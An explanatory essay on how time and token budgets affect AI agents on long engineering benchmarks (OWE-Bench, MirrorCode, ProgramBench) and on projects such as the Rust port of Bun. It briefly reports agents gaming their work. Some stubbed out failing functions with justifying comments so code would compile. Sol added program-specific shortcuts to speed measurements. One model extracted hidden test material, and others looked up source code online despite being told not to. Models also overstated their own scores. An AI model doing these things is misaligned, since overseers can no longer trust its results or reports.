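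Like AutoDataBench, this test changed more than the time limit. The instructions also differed for each limit, and those for 1,200 seconds steered the agent towards XGBoost, a widely used program for making predictions from tables. Better advice could explain some of the improvement. The medians also exclude failed runs, so they do not show whether a longer limit made an agent more likely to submit anything valid. Pinchuk acknowledges that, with only five runs per result, some of the 17 setbacks may be noise.

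### Agents that know their deadline

An agent that knows it has twenty minutes may work differently from the start, so its result after four minutes may differ from what it would have achieved with a four-minute limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gives evidence of this from Malena, an agent that builds machine-learning systems and runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its instructions were nearly identical in every run except for the stated time limit and the reminders of the time left. Results improved steadily as the limit increased, but results after the same elapsed time also differed considerably depending on the limit. The researchers suggest that the agent adjusts how long it explores new approaches before refining one.

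This makes it risky to estimate experts' performance under a short time limit from the early part of a longer run, as RE-Bench does. An expert who has eight hours can spend the first two reading and making a rough plan. If she had been told to finish in two, she might have submitted a quick improvement after one, and the agents' early lead would have been smaller.

Agents may also leave much of a long time limit unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents research questions that no automatic test could settle. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again.

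## Engineering tasks with time limits from minutes to 18 hours

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the time limit matters in long engineering jobs. It tested fourteen models on 26 tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, then retested six of them on every task with shorter limits, the shortest under two minutes.

Experts in each field wrote the tasks. Eight involve making software run faster or take up less space. Six are machine learning tasks, such as training a small language model to solve chess puzzles, and seven are scientific computing tasks, such as locating a series of earthquakes. The other five are physical engineering tasks, such as designing concrete buildings. The agent starts from an existing solution and can test its improvements on provided cases. A separate program then scores the final version on hidden cases that the agent cannot query. The tasks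 have no pass mark, so the agent has to decide when to stop.

As on RE-Bench, the starting solution scores 0%, but 100% is a ceiling instead of a reference solution, and scores can't fall outside this range. Six ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle. Most of the others are estimates of what current technology could achieve, and an estimate that is too high lowers every model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best average so far, 54.6%, but this doesn't mean that it achieved 55% of what a human expert would.

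The scores are also low because Cole and colleagues kept only hard tasks. They rejected a task if a leading model averaged at least two thirds of the way to the ceiling over three attempts. About 400 tasks passed the automatic checks, and 26 ended up in the benchmark. Cole and colleagues also work for Mercor, which sells training data. Its *APEX Benchmarks* page offers more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for training models, and a test on which the best models fall short helps to sell them. These are reasons to be wary of the absolute scores. They matter less when comparing a model's scores under different time limits, because the tasks and ceilings stay the same.

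### Designing an aircraft

In one task, the agent has eight hours to design an electric aircraft for a mission modelled on the Design/Build/Fly aircraft competition. It receives a brief, a working but mediocre design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It cannot run the simulator that will grade the aircraft, but it has twelve practice flights and a limited budget for measuring parts on a test bench. Between these tests, it writes its own physics models and uses them to improve the design.

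After the agent submits its aircraft, the private simulator flies it 34 times on three kinds of mission, with variations in the wind, build and mechanisms. The starting design earns 0.227 on the task's scale, whose maximum is 1. Scores are reported as percentages, with the starting design at 0% and the maximum at 100%, so a design that earns 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.227) / (1 − 0.227), or 48%. Each of the fourteen models made eight attempts, and the average score was 29%. Only one of the 112 attempts, by Fable 5.2, reached the maximum.

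### From two minutes to the full limit

The table shows the average score across all 26 tasks, in per cent. The second column converts each share of the limit into time for an eight-hour task, the median length.

| Share of limit | Time on an eight-hour task | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 3.75 minutes | 2.9 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
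| 1/64 | 7.5 minutes | 4.9 | 4.2 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1/32 | 15 minutes | 9.0 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1/16 | 30 minutes | 14.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 | 17.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 1/8 | 1 hour | 22.1 | 14.4 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 1/4 | 2 hours | 34.1 | 21.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 1/2 | 4 hours | 43.5 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Full | 8 hours | 54.6 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 12.4 | 11.8 |

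Every model improved each time the limit doubled. For OpenAI's two models, Astra and Sol, each doubling added about 5 points. For Anthropic's two, Fable and Opus, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained only about 11 points over the whole range, and with 18 hours they still did worse than Astra did with half an hour.

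Each doubling of time adds more hours than the last, so similar gains per doubling mean smaller gains per hour. On an eight-hour task, Fable gained 12 points when its time went from one hour to two, and 11 points when it went from four hours to eight. The second step added four hours rather than one, so the gain per extra hour was about a quarter as large.

Astra and Sol use more of the available time than the Claude models. Astra and Sol work almost until the end of any limit, and at the shortest one Astra ran out of time in 90% of its runs and Sol in 75%. The Claude models stop on their own, Fable after 82% to 88% of the limit and Opus after 60% to 75%. Astra and Sol also often start tests in the background and keep working while the tests run. At the shorter limits, the median run of either model spends at least 93% of its time generating text, so waiting for tools hardly slows it down.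 For the Claude models, that share is between 32% and 73%.

OpenAI's models keep working while the tests run, which probably explains much of their lead when time is short. The Claude models gain more from long limits, even though they still spend about half their time waiting. This may be partly because they read and write more. At the full limit, Fable averages 211 million tokens per task and Astra 89 million. Astra scores higher than Fable at any token count that Astra's runs reach, and Fable overtakes it only by using more tokens.

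Which of them is the better model depends on when the user needs the result. With an hour for an eight-hour task, Astra leads by more than 5 points. With two hours they are about level, and with all eight Fable leads by 10. A test with a one-hour limit would have ranked Astra first, and the same test with an eight-hour limit would have ranked Fable first. Opus and Sol are closer, but Opus trails at every shorter limit and only catches up at the full one. (Money gives another order, with Sol ahead of all the others from about 33 cents to $50 per attempt.)

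The choice of tasks may have exaggerated Fable's lead. Cole and colleagues used Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and the older Fable 5.1 to screen out easy tasks, but not Fable 5.2. They may therefore have removed tasks on which Astra does well with plenty of time, while keeping some on which only Fable 5.2 does well. This can't explain the whole difference between the families, because Opus was also used for screening and still gained 10 points from the last doubling, about twice as much as Astra or Sol.

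An earlier benchmark with even longer runs gives some idea of how such curves continue. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, in software, science, mathematics, office work and games, on which agents work for at least 12 hours. Unlike the agents in OWE-Bench, they can submit their work to the hidden judge during the run and learn from its feedback. The researchers fitted the average score with the curve

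S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β is how steeply it rises. On this curve, the gain per doubling grows until t_mid and shrinks afterwards. If OWE-Bench scores follow a similar curve, the Claude models were still in the early part of theirs, and their gains of 10 points per doubling would eventually shrink.

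The S-shaped curve in *EdgeBench* fits the average scores extremely closely, but this is only limited evidence for that particular curve. *EdgeBench* records the best score so far, which can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the irregularities. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, and even a straight line on a logarithmic time axis is typically off by only 0.7 points out of 100. *EdgeBench* also predicted the scores at 12 hours to within a point from the first six and a half hours, but that is less than one doubling ahead. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then suddenly improve, so the average curve is of little use in deciding whether to run a particular task for another night.

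### What a longer deadline changes

Opus stops well before its time limit, but the limit still affects its work. On the aircraft task, Cole and colleagues told it that it had four hours in some runs and eight in others. The runs with the eight-hour limit scored 14.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7), although 38 of the 48 finished within four hours. Since no run reached its limit, the only difference was what the researchers had told the agent. The same change added 7.1 points on a storm surge forecasting task, where 40 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit also finished within four hours.

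In the aircraft runs, Opus always used all twelve practice flights, then submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left, because it could no longer test changes. When it expected to have four hours, it made the twelfth flight after about 51 minutes, and when it expected eight, after about 79 minutes. The longer deadline therefore led Opus to do more work between flights.

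With a sixteen-hour limit, it spread the flights out about four times as far as with an eight-hour limit. It worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 2.5, and scored another 10.8 points higher. The score gain is less certain. Its confidence interval is 2.1 to 19.3, and the eight-hour runs used for comparison took place three days earlier.

A user who needed the aircraft in four hours would probably get a better design by telling Opus that it had eight. But ten of the 48 runs took more than four hours, so the design would be late about one time in five. The extra work would also use more tokens.

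The trick wouldn't work with every model. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, flew its twelve flights at the same pace, and scored the same. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models that were allowed twice as many actions answered after the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but they made about twice as many calls to a source that kept failing and succeeded no more often. An agent can also sleep until its time is up, which *AgentTime* (2026) records as a separate outcome when it tests whether agents can control their own runtime.

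The way an agent is told about time also affects its performance. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested models in negotiations with a deadline. The models often did better when shown the time remaining, but repeating the original deadline at every turn didn't reliably help.

### One long run or two half-length runs

Someone with eight hours of agent time could run an agent once for eight hours, or twice for four hours each and keep the better result. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, using Opus and Sol on five tasks. For each model and task, they made 48 full-length runs and 48 pairs of half-length runs. From each pair, they submitted the solution that did better on the provided cases, which an agent or user could also do without seeing the hidden cases.

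A single full-length run scored 5.7 points more than two half-length runs when the provided cases were used to choose between their solutions. An average half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length one, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. The choice was right in 69% of pairs, but even a perfect choice would have left the pair 3.4 points behind. The full-length run led by 13 points on training a language model to handle longer texts, by 8 on the aircraft task and by 7 on the concrete buildings task. On the other two tasks, there was practically no difference.

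On RE-Bench, by contrast, some 2024 agents did best with many 30-minute runs. Newer agents seem better at building on their own work, and *EdgeBench* also found that one continuous run beat several independent ones. But OWE-Bench compared only two half-length runs with one full-length run, so it doesn't show how eight or sixteen shorter runs would have done.

Splitting still makes sense for someone in a hurry. Two half-length runs in parallel use about as much computation as one full-length run and finish in half the time. They score 5.7 points lower than the full-length run but 4.0 points higher than a single half-length run.

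### Late gains and late mistakes

On the concrete-building task and another about arranging a program's functions in memory, the hidden score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run, but by only 2 in the last quarter. Some of this drop is expected, since the second quarter doubles the time spent and the last adds only a third. But the gain per doubling also fell, from about 9 points to about 5.

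Half-length runs finished one point below the score that full-length runs had reached halfway through, a difference well within the margin of error. On these two tasks, a tighter deadline didn't make the agents more focused, and the early part of a long run was a fair guide to what a short one would have achieved. This wasn't true of the aircraft runs, where Opus worked more slowly from the start when it expected more time.

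The researchers then gave 192 finished solutions to new runs of the same models for one more hour of work. The average gain was half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sol improved by 2 to 3 points on each task. Opus improved its buildings by a similar amount but made its memory layouts 5 points worse. The new runs had the finished solution but none of the earlier run's notes or reasoning, so an agent that continued its own run might have gained more.

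An agent can also make its work worse by continuing to change it. In OWE-Bench, only the last submission counts, and on average it scored less than 2 points below the best one from the same run. The gap was larger on the aircraft task, at 4.7 points on the task's own scale, because some agents kept changing a good design and eventually submitted a worse one. This mistake is easy to make because the agent can't calculate its score on this task and soon runs out of practice flights.

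### Passing the provided cases

For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could score each final solution on both the provided and the hidden cases. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases. Part of this difference comes from two tasks whose hidden cases are, by design, from new machines or new regions. Without those tasks, the difference is 12 points.

The gap varies greatly between tasks. It is almost zero for chess puzzles, since the hidden puzzles resemble the provided ones and a model that has learned to solve one set can usually solve the other. It is 19 points for a task in which the AI builds computer models of machine parts from drawings. The best attempt by Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly but did poorly on similar hidden parts. It scored 0.14 on a flange, which it gave the wrong outline, and 0 on a bracket, where it replaced the leaning support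 with a short, straight block.

Software can fail more abruptly. Of 896 attempts at the eight software tasks, 134 (about one in seven) passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. A company that relied on the provided checks would have accepted all 134 programs.

After each run, the researchers gave the model its instructions and the full record of its work, and asked it to predict its score on the hidden cases. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. They also gave a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but the score fell within that range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%. Although they were told about the difference between provided and hidden cases, the models expected a gap of only 5.5 points between the two scores.

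The provided cases are more useful for choosing between solutions. Picking the best of eight attempts by its score on these cases raised the score on the hidden cases by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain from a perfect choice. In software, this method achieved only a third of the possible gain, partly because some of the programs that scored best on the provided cases didn't work at all on the hidden ones.

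### Why more checking did not help

The agents were too optimistic even though they usually checked their work. In 89% of runs, the agent had estimated its own score, and in half of the runs it mentioned a risk that the work might fail on new cases. The predictions from those runs were no more accurate than the rest.

Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on the 192 finished solutions under two instructions, one neutral and one asking them to validate every change. The second told agents to compare each new version with the old one on the provided cases and keep the old one if nothing was better. It made agents more cautious, and they returned the solution unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%. But the average hidden scores under the two instructions differed by no more than a tenth of a point. Of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, 80 had maintained or improved its score on the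 provided cases, so repeating those checks would not have revealed the decline.

Checks of this kind can widen the gap. Sol's programs for rebuilding machine parts compare each part they produce with the input and use the result to correct it. When the researchers disabled these comparisons, scores fell by 26 points on the hidden cases and by 47 on the provided cases, which the agent had used to develop the comparisons.

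The agents needed to test their work on a different kind of case. In a task to speed up MicroPython, a version of the Python programming language for small devices, Sol added shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the part that runs all programs. It then measured speed on those same practice programs, which ran faster. In another task, Opus built a data store but never tested it at full size with an unusual first batch of a million rows. More tests on smaller batches could not have shown how the store would handle that batch.

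## Rebuilding whole programs in runs of hours to weeks

An agent rebuilding an existing program can invent a new test case and find the correct output immediately by running the original. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, is designed around this kind of checking. Agents have to recreate 25 programs without seeing their source code, and one run lasted 19 days.

### What the agent sees and how it works

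The programs range from simple Unix utilities to interpreters (which run code written in a particular programming language) and tools for cryptography and compression. All take typed commands and print text. The agent receives the program's documentation, example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not open. It has no internet access and can't use other people's code libraries. The researchers choose the programming language for the new version.

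Suppose the documentation describes a command that removes a species from an evolutionary tree, but not what happens when the species isn't in the tree. The agent can run the original program with an invented name and copy the error message. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, so the new program must also reproduce any bug that affects a test.

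Once the agent has a draft, it can use a tool that scores the code on the visible tests without ending the session. It can run the original program and its own version on a failed test, compare their outputs, repair the code and score it again. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold condenses it so the agent can continue, which lets a run last for days.

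Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Some come from the original program's test suite, some come from real data, and others were written with help from a language model. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden. The agent solves a task only if its program passes every test, visible and hidden.

An agent that only stores the expected outputs in a table fails the hidden tests. An agent might also submit a program that calls the original, so the researchers copy its code to a separate environment where the original doesn't exist. Scoring also runs where the agent can't access it. These precautions seem reasonable, since GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden material in METR's tests. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

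### Fourteen hours on gotree

Gotree is a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks.

The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates. Gotree therefore remained unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect. Most users would probably agree, unless they needed that command.

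At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours, or about 6 to 49 times the agent's 14 hours. Counting nights and weekends, the engineer takes 24 to 204 times as long. If both start at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the agent finishes at 11 p.m. that day, and the engineer finishes between the end of the following week and about four months later.

All of these ratios depend on a guess about how long people would need. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's lead developer, says in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the team has no data on this. He was discussing another program of about 16,000 lines, which converts a simple text format into web pages, and he called his own estimate of several weeks "extremely speculative". METR's time horizons, by contrast, are based on timed work by professionals wherever METR has it. The top of the gotree range is more than eight times the bottom, and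 the true figure could still lie outside it.

Even if an engineer needed only one working week, half the lowest estimate, that would be nearly three times the agent's 14 hours. The $251 would pay an engineer for about two and a half hours at $100 an hour. But few engineers would now do this job without AI, so the comparison is better evidence of what the model can do than of what an employer would save.

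### What a ten-dollar limit would have missed

Many coding benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent between $1 and $10, usually within minutes or hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the gotree run spent its money evenly, a $10 limit would have ended it after 33 minutes, at 4% of its total spending. The benchmark would have recorded a failure, and nobody could have told from the score whether the model was unable to do the job or had barely started.

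The 19-day run, on one of the largest programs, cost $2,600, so $10 would have paid for less than two hours of it. Epoch AI presents the run as an example of a generous budget but does not say on its MirrorCode page whether the finished program passed. The run shows that an agent can work for nearly three weeks without human help, but not that the result was worth $2,600. The run cost $5.70 an hour, compared with about $18 for gotree, possibly because the agent used a cheaper model or spent more of its time waiting for tests.

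The results across all 25 programs are better evidence that long runs can be worthwhile. The MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the programs had at least one run with a perfect score, and that four more had a run that scored above 99%. Gotree must be one of those four. Successful gotree runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in several programming languages, cost between $100 and $400.

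The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate of any model, 56%. The share of programs solved overall, 17 out of 25 or 68%, is higher because it counts every program on which any model had at least one perfect run.

The Decoder adds that every model still failed on the most complex tasks. That is true of some programs, but size did not always explain the failures. Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl, a configuration language from Apple whose original has 61,000 lines. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Line counts can also be misleading. One MirrorCode program only selects and reorders table columns but is listed at 87,000 lines, probably because the figure covers the whole toolkit it belongs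 to.

Pkl also offers some evidence that a larger token budget helps. Before the release, Adamczewski said that the best models made substantial progress on the hardest programs, such as Pkl, within about a billion tokens but did not finish them. His best guess was that they would finish with more tokens. The later success on Pkl fits that guess, and the paper's limit of a billion tokens did not apply to large programs. A better model may also have helped. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

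The June scores are old, and Epoch AI runs its current leaderboard differently. It leaves out the small programs and tests each model on the other 15 in two programming languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The June tests had no time limit, so the 19-day run would exceed the new limit. A better model could also score below 56% on this leaderboard because the easy programs are gone.

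An agent with a budget of ten billion tokens would use nearly all of it on reading. Even if it wrote 80 tokens a second for seven days without a pause, it would produce only about 48 million, less than half a percent of the budget. The reading adds up because the agent rereads much of the same conversation at every step. If it reads 200,000 tokens each time, ten billion are enough for 50,000 steps.

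### The same model on ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which came out a month before MirrorCode, set a very similar task but found nearly the opposite. It gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, and no model passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.7 again did best but passed at least 95% of the tests on only six programs.

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
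|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Share of tests the agent can run | about two thirds | none |
| Time limit | none | 6 hours |
| Other limit | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs | 1,000 steps |
| Spending by Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Solve rate of Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

The ProgramBench score was exactly zero because a rebuilt program has to pass every test, and a typical program there has 770. If a program had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.99^770, or about one in 2,300. At 99.9% per test, it would be 46%. Real failures cluster because one fault can break many tests, but a nearly correct program will still usually fail at least one. A looser pass mark doesn't close the gap with MirrorCode, where 21 of the 25 programs had a run that passed at least 99% of the tests.

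The size of the programs can't explain it either, because the models also failed on ProgramBench's small programs. The benchmark includes some very large ones, such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, which would be hard under any rules. But its median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and its smallest has 212.

The difference in spending looks like a better explanation. Running Opus 4.7 on gotree cost 66 times as much as running it on an average ProgramBench task. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the limits they set did not hold the models back, because the agents ended 98.1% of runs by submitting their work. Only Opus 4.6 ran out of time with any frequency, in about one run in seven.

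That argument is weaker than it seems because a time limit can change an agent's work even if the agent never reaches the limit, as happened on the aircraft task in OWE-Bench. Still, higher spending did not reliably help on ProgramBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent seven times as much per program as Opus 4.7 but came close to a full solution only about half as often.

The agents probably stopped early because they had no failing test to work on. On MirrorCode, 40 failed tests would show an agent that its program is unfinished and where to look. On ProgramBench, the agent never sees a test, so a program can look finished once it handles every input the agent has come up with. GPT-5.4 was the extreme case, with an average of only 16 model calls per program. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it.

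The hidden tests also cover inputs that the agent rebuilding the program may never think of. Yang and colleagues wrote them using an agent that could read the source code. It tracked which lines the tests had run and wrote new tests to reach the rest. The rebuilding agent can't do this because it has only the documentation and the running program.

Yang and colleagues answer that an agent can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the same command on the original. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that relied on an undocumented option. The tasks are therefore possible in principle, but an agent still has to think of the commands that reveal each behaviour. On a typical program, Opus 4.7 used about 35 of its commands to examine or run the original. Even though one command can try several inputs, this is little preparation for 770 tests.

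In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang says that ProgramBench tests curiosity, and that a model that hasn't explored the original program enough will fail however well it writes code. FFmpeg, for example, handles so many audio and video formats that an agent would have to try a wide range of files. Adamczewski thinks agents can keep working on MirrorCode through many times more text than they can read at once because the task is so exact that they know how much progress they have made.

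The two explanations are compatible. A large budget helps when an agent can see what is still wrong, but visible tests are of little use if it has to stop after $10. MirrorCode agents had both visible tests and large budgets, while ProgramBench agents had no visible tests and, in practice, did not run for long. Separating the two effects would require showing ProgramBench agents two thirds of the tests and changing nothing else.

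Clark sees MirrorCode as evidence that an agent can learn how an unfamiliar program works purely from the outside. ProgramBench tests that ability more strictly because its agents have to work out for themselves what to look for. Models from spring 2026 were much worse at this than at repairing known failures.

But they were already improving. Within a week of the launch, GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. On 11 May, the *ProgramBench* leaderboard listed GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, with one program solved and 27 nearly finished, passing at least 95% of the tests. It had used the same simple scaffold as the earlier models, so more reasoning or a better model can make up for some of the missing tests.

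Yang guessed at about that time that in a year or a year and a half, a model might solve 80% of the programs. AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench*, a page that collects scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.6% on 1 September. The page doesn't specify whether this is the share of programs solved or of tests passed, so the score doesn't prove that the model can rebuild 175 of the 200 programs.

### Remembered code

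All the ProgramBench programs and MirrorCode's public ones are open source, so their code may well have been in the models' training data. An agent that has memorized gotree's code has an advantage that the engineers in the 2-to-17-week estimate would not have.

Epoch AI checked the models for signs that they had memorised the programs. The agents rebuilt several programs they showed no signs of having memorised, and failed on some where there were signs. Epoch concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but can't rule out that it helped. A model may also remember how a program is organised without being able to reproduce its code, which would be harder to detect.

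Results from ProgramBench support the same conclusion. The models had probably seen SQLite and FFmpeg far more often than gotree, but they still couldn't rebuild either of them. Yang and colleagues also made the agents write in a different language from the original, which should make remembered code less useful. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved by about 4%, and the others hardly changed. The Opus models may have relied partly on memory, but the GPT models' improvement suggests that the choice of language matters for other reasons too. GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix in Python, although the original is in another language.

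Looking up the original source code is a more immediate problem than remembering it. When Yang and colleagues gave four of the models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged three of them for cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for finding the source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. The researchers then decided to keep the agents offline, as MirrorCode does.

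### A specification that nobody had to write

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that MirrorCode gives the models ideal conditions. He thought most of the programs were collections of standard functions with little overall design, so an agent could break the job into small, familiar pieces. He considered 56% a poor result for such a task and thought it came mainly from the simplest programs.

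He is probably right about the conditions. A toolkit with 40 commands can be much easier to divide up than a program of the same size whose parts all depend on one another. But he underrates the result. Pkl is not a collection of small functions, and most of the programs the agents failed to solve perfectly were either nearly complete or among the hardest in the set.

His objection matters more when applying the result to ordinary software work. The people who first wrote gotree had to decide which commands biologists needed and what each should print. The agent only had to copy those decisions, and it could run the original program to check whenever the documentation was unclear. A customer who wants new software can rarely describe it that precisely, and may change her mind when she sees the first version. The human estimate also covers only the copying, so it can't be used to guess how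 long the agent would have needed to invent gotree.

Some real jobs require this kind of rebuilding, such as replacing a program whose source code is lost or moving one to another language, but matching the old program's output is only part of what the owner needs. Neither benchmark's tests measure whether the new program is as fast as the old one or easy to maintain. Among ProgramBench's better solutions, the typical rebuild put in three files what the original had spread over fifteen.

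## Porting Bun in eleven days, and other projects by many agents

The owner of a program can give agents its source code as well as a running copy. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner did this with Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript with more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, written in the programming language Zig. Up to 64 agents at a time translated it into another language, Rust, in eleven days.

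Most of what is known about the project comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and also makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because of crashes and memory leaks. Zig programmers have to write the code that frees memory, and Bun's team kept finding places where that code ran twice or not at all. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

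### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents took items from a list, did the work and reviewed it. He and the model first spent three hours writing a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second document. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448.

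Typically, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code set another library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it could have caused the kind of crash Sumner wanted to get rid of.

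By 4 p.m. on 4 May, nine hours after the first commit (a saved set of changes), the agents had added about 760,000 lines of code. None of it worked yet, and they spent most of the next nine days getting it to work. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's workflow divided among sixteen groups of four agents. Once the program started, the agents moved on to the failing tests.

Bun's tests were already written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust version without translation. On Linux, they make almost 1.4 million checks in 60,624 tests. These cover Bun's features, check for memory leaks and put the machine under heavy load. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests.

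Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed the workflow instead of repairing the code by hand. When he asked the agents to make everything compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments justifying the change. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

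Up to the merge, the model cost about $165,000 at list prices. That leaves out Sumner's time, the computers and all later work. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year, which would have cost $600,000 at $100 an hour and 2,000 hours each. But he says the team would never have done the port by hand.

### After the merge

On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was available only as a preview. Anthropic had been using it in its agent Claude Code since 17 June. In July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked this and found 563 Rust file names in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

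By then, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs only in the developers' version, so the version that users received never added the file to the list, and automatic page reloading broke for some projects. The fault was easy to miss because the developers' version worked.

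In another case, an agent filled in a temporary number and left a comment saying to replace it later. Nobody did, and the limit on the number of file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded it and crashed. The test suite hadn't caught either fault, despite its million checks.

The port also improved Bun. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixed. In his test, packaging the same small project 2,000 times used 6.7 gigabytes of memory in the old version and 0.6 in the new one. Most web server and build tests ran 2% to 5% faster. However, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly. These blocks are often needed because Bun still relies on libraries written in C and C++.

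### Three other long runs

Sumner's agents had an existing program to follow. In three other projects, agents wrote software from scratch.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). A 2026 summary of Carlini's article, published under the same title, says that the compiler also handles three widely used databases, but that he couldn't fix some limitations, such as the lack of support for 16-bit x86 code.

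Cursor, which makes a programming editor, let agents work on a web browser for a week. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system needed no intervention once it started. He describes the code as almost entirely runnable, but the browser was a research project that Cursor never meant for outside use.

The shortest run probably used only one agent. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes how GPT-5.3-Codex worked for about 25 hours and used about 13 million tokens to build a design tool with shared editing, comments and a version history.

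| | Bun port | C compiler | Browser | Design tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 2 weeks | 1 week | about 25 hours |
| Agents at once | up to about 64 | 16 | several hundred in most runs | apparently 1 |
| Model cost | about $165,000 | about $20,000 | not given | not given |
| Lines added | about 1 million | 100,000 | not given | about 30,000 |
| Verifier | Bun's own tests | tests and building real programs | compiler; no test results given | tests and code checks after each milestone |
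| Result | passed all tests; 19 known new faults, since fixed | builds Linux 6.9 on three kinds of processor | mostly runs; not for outside use | works; not ready for production |
| Reported by | Sumner, Anthropic | Carlini, Anthropic; time from Ars Technica | Lin, Cursor | OpenAI |

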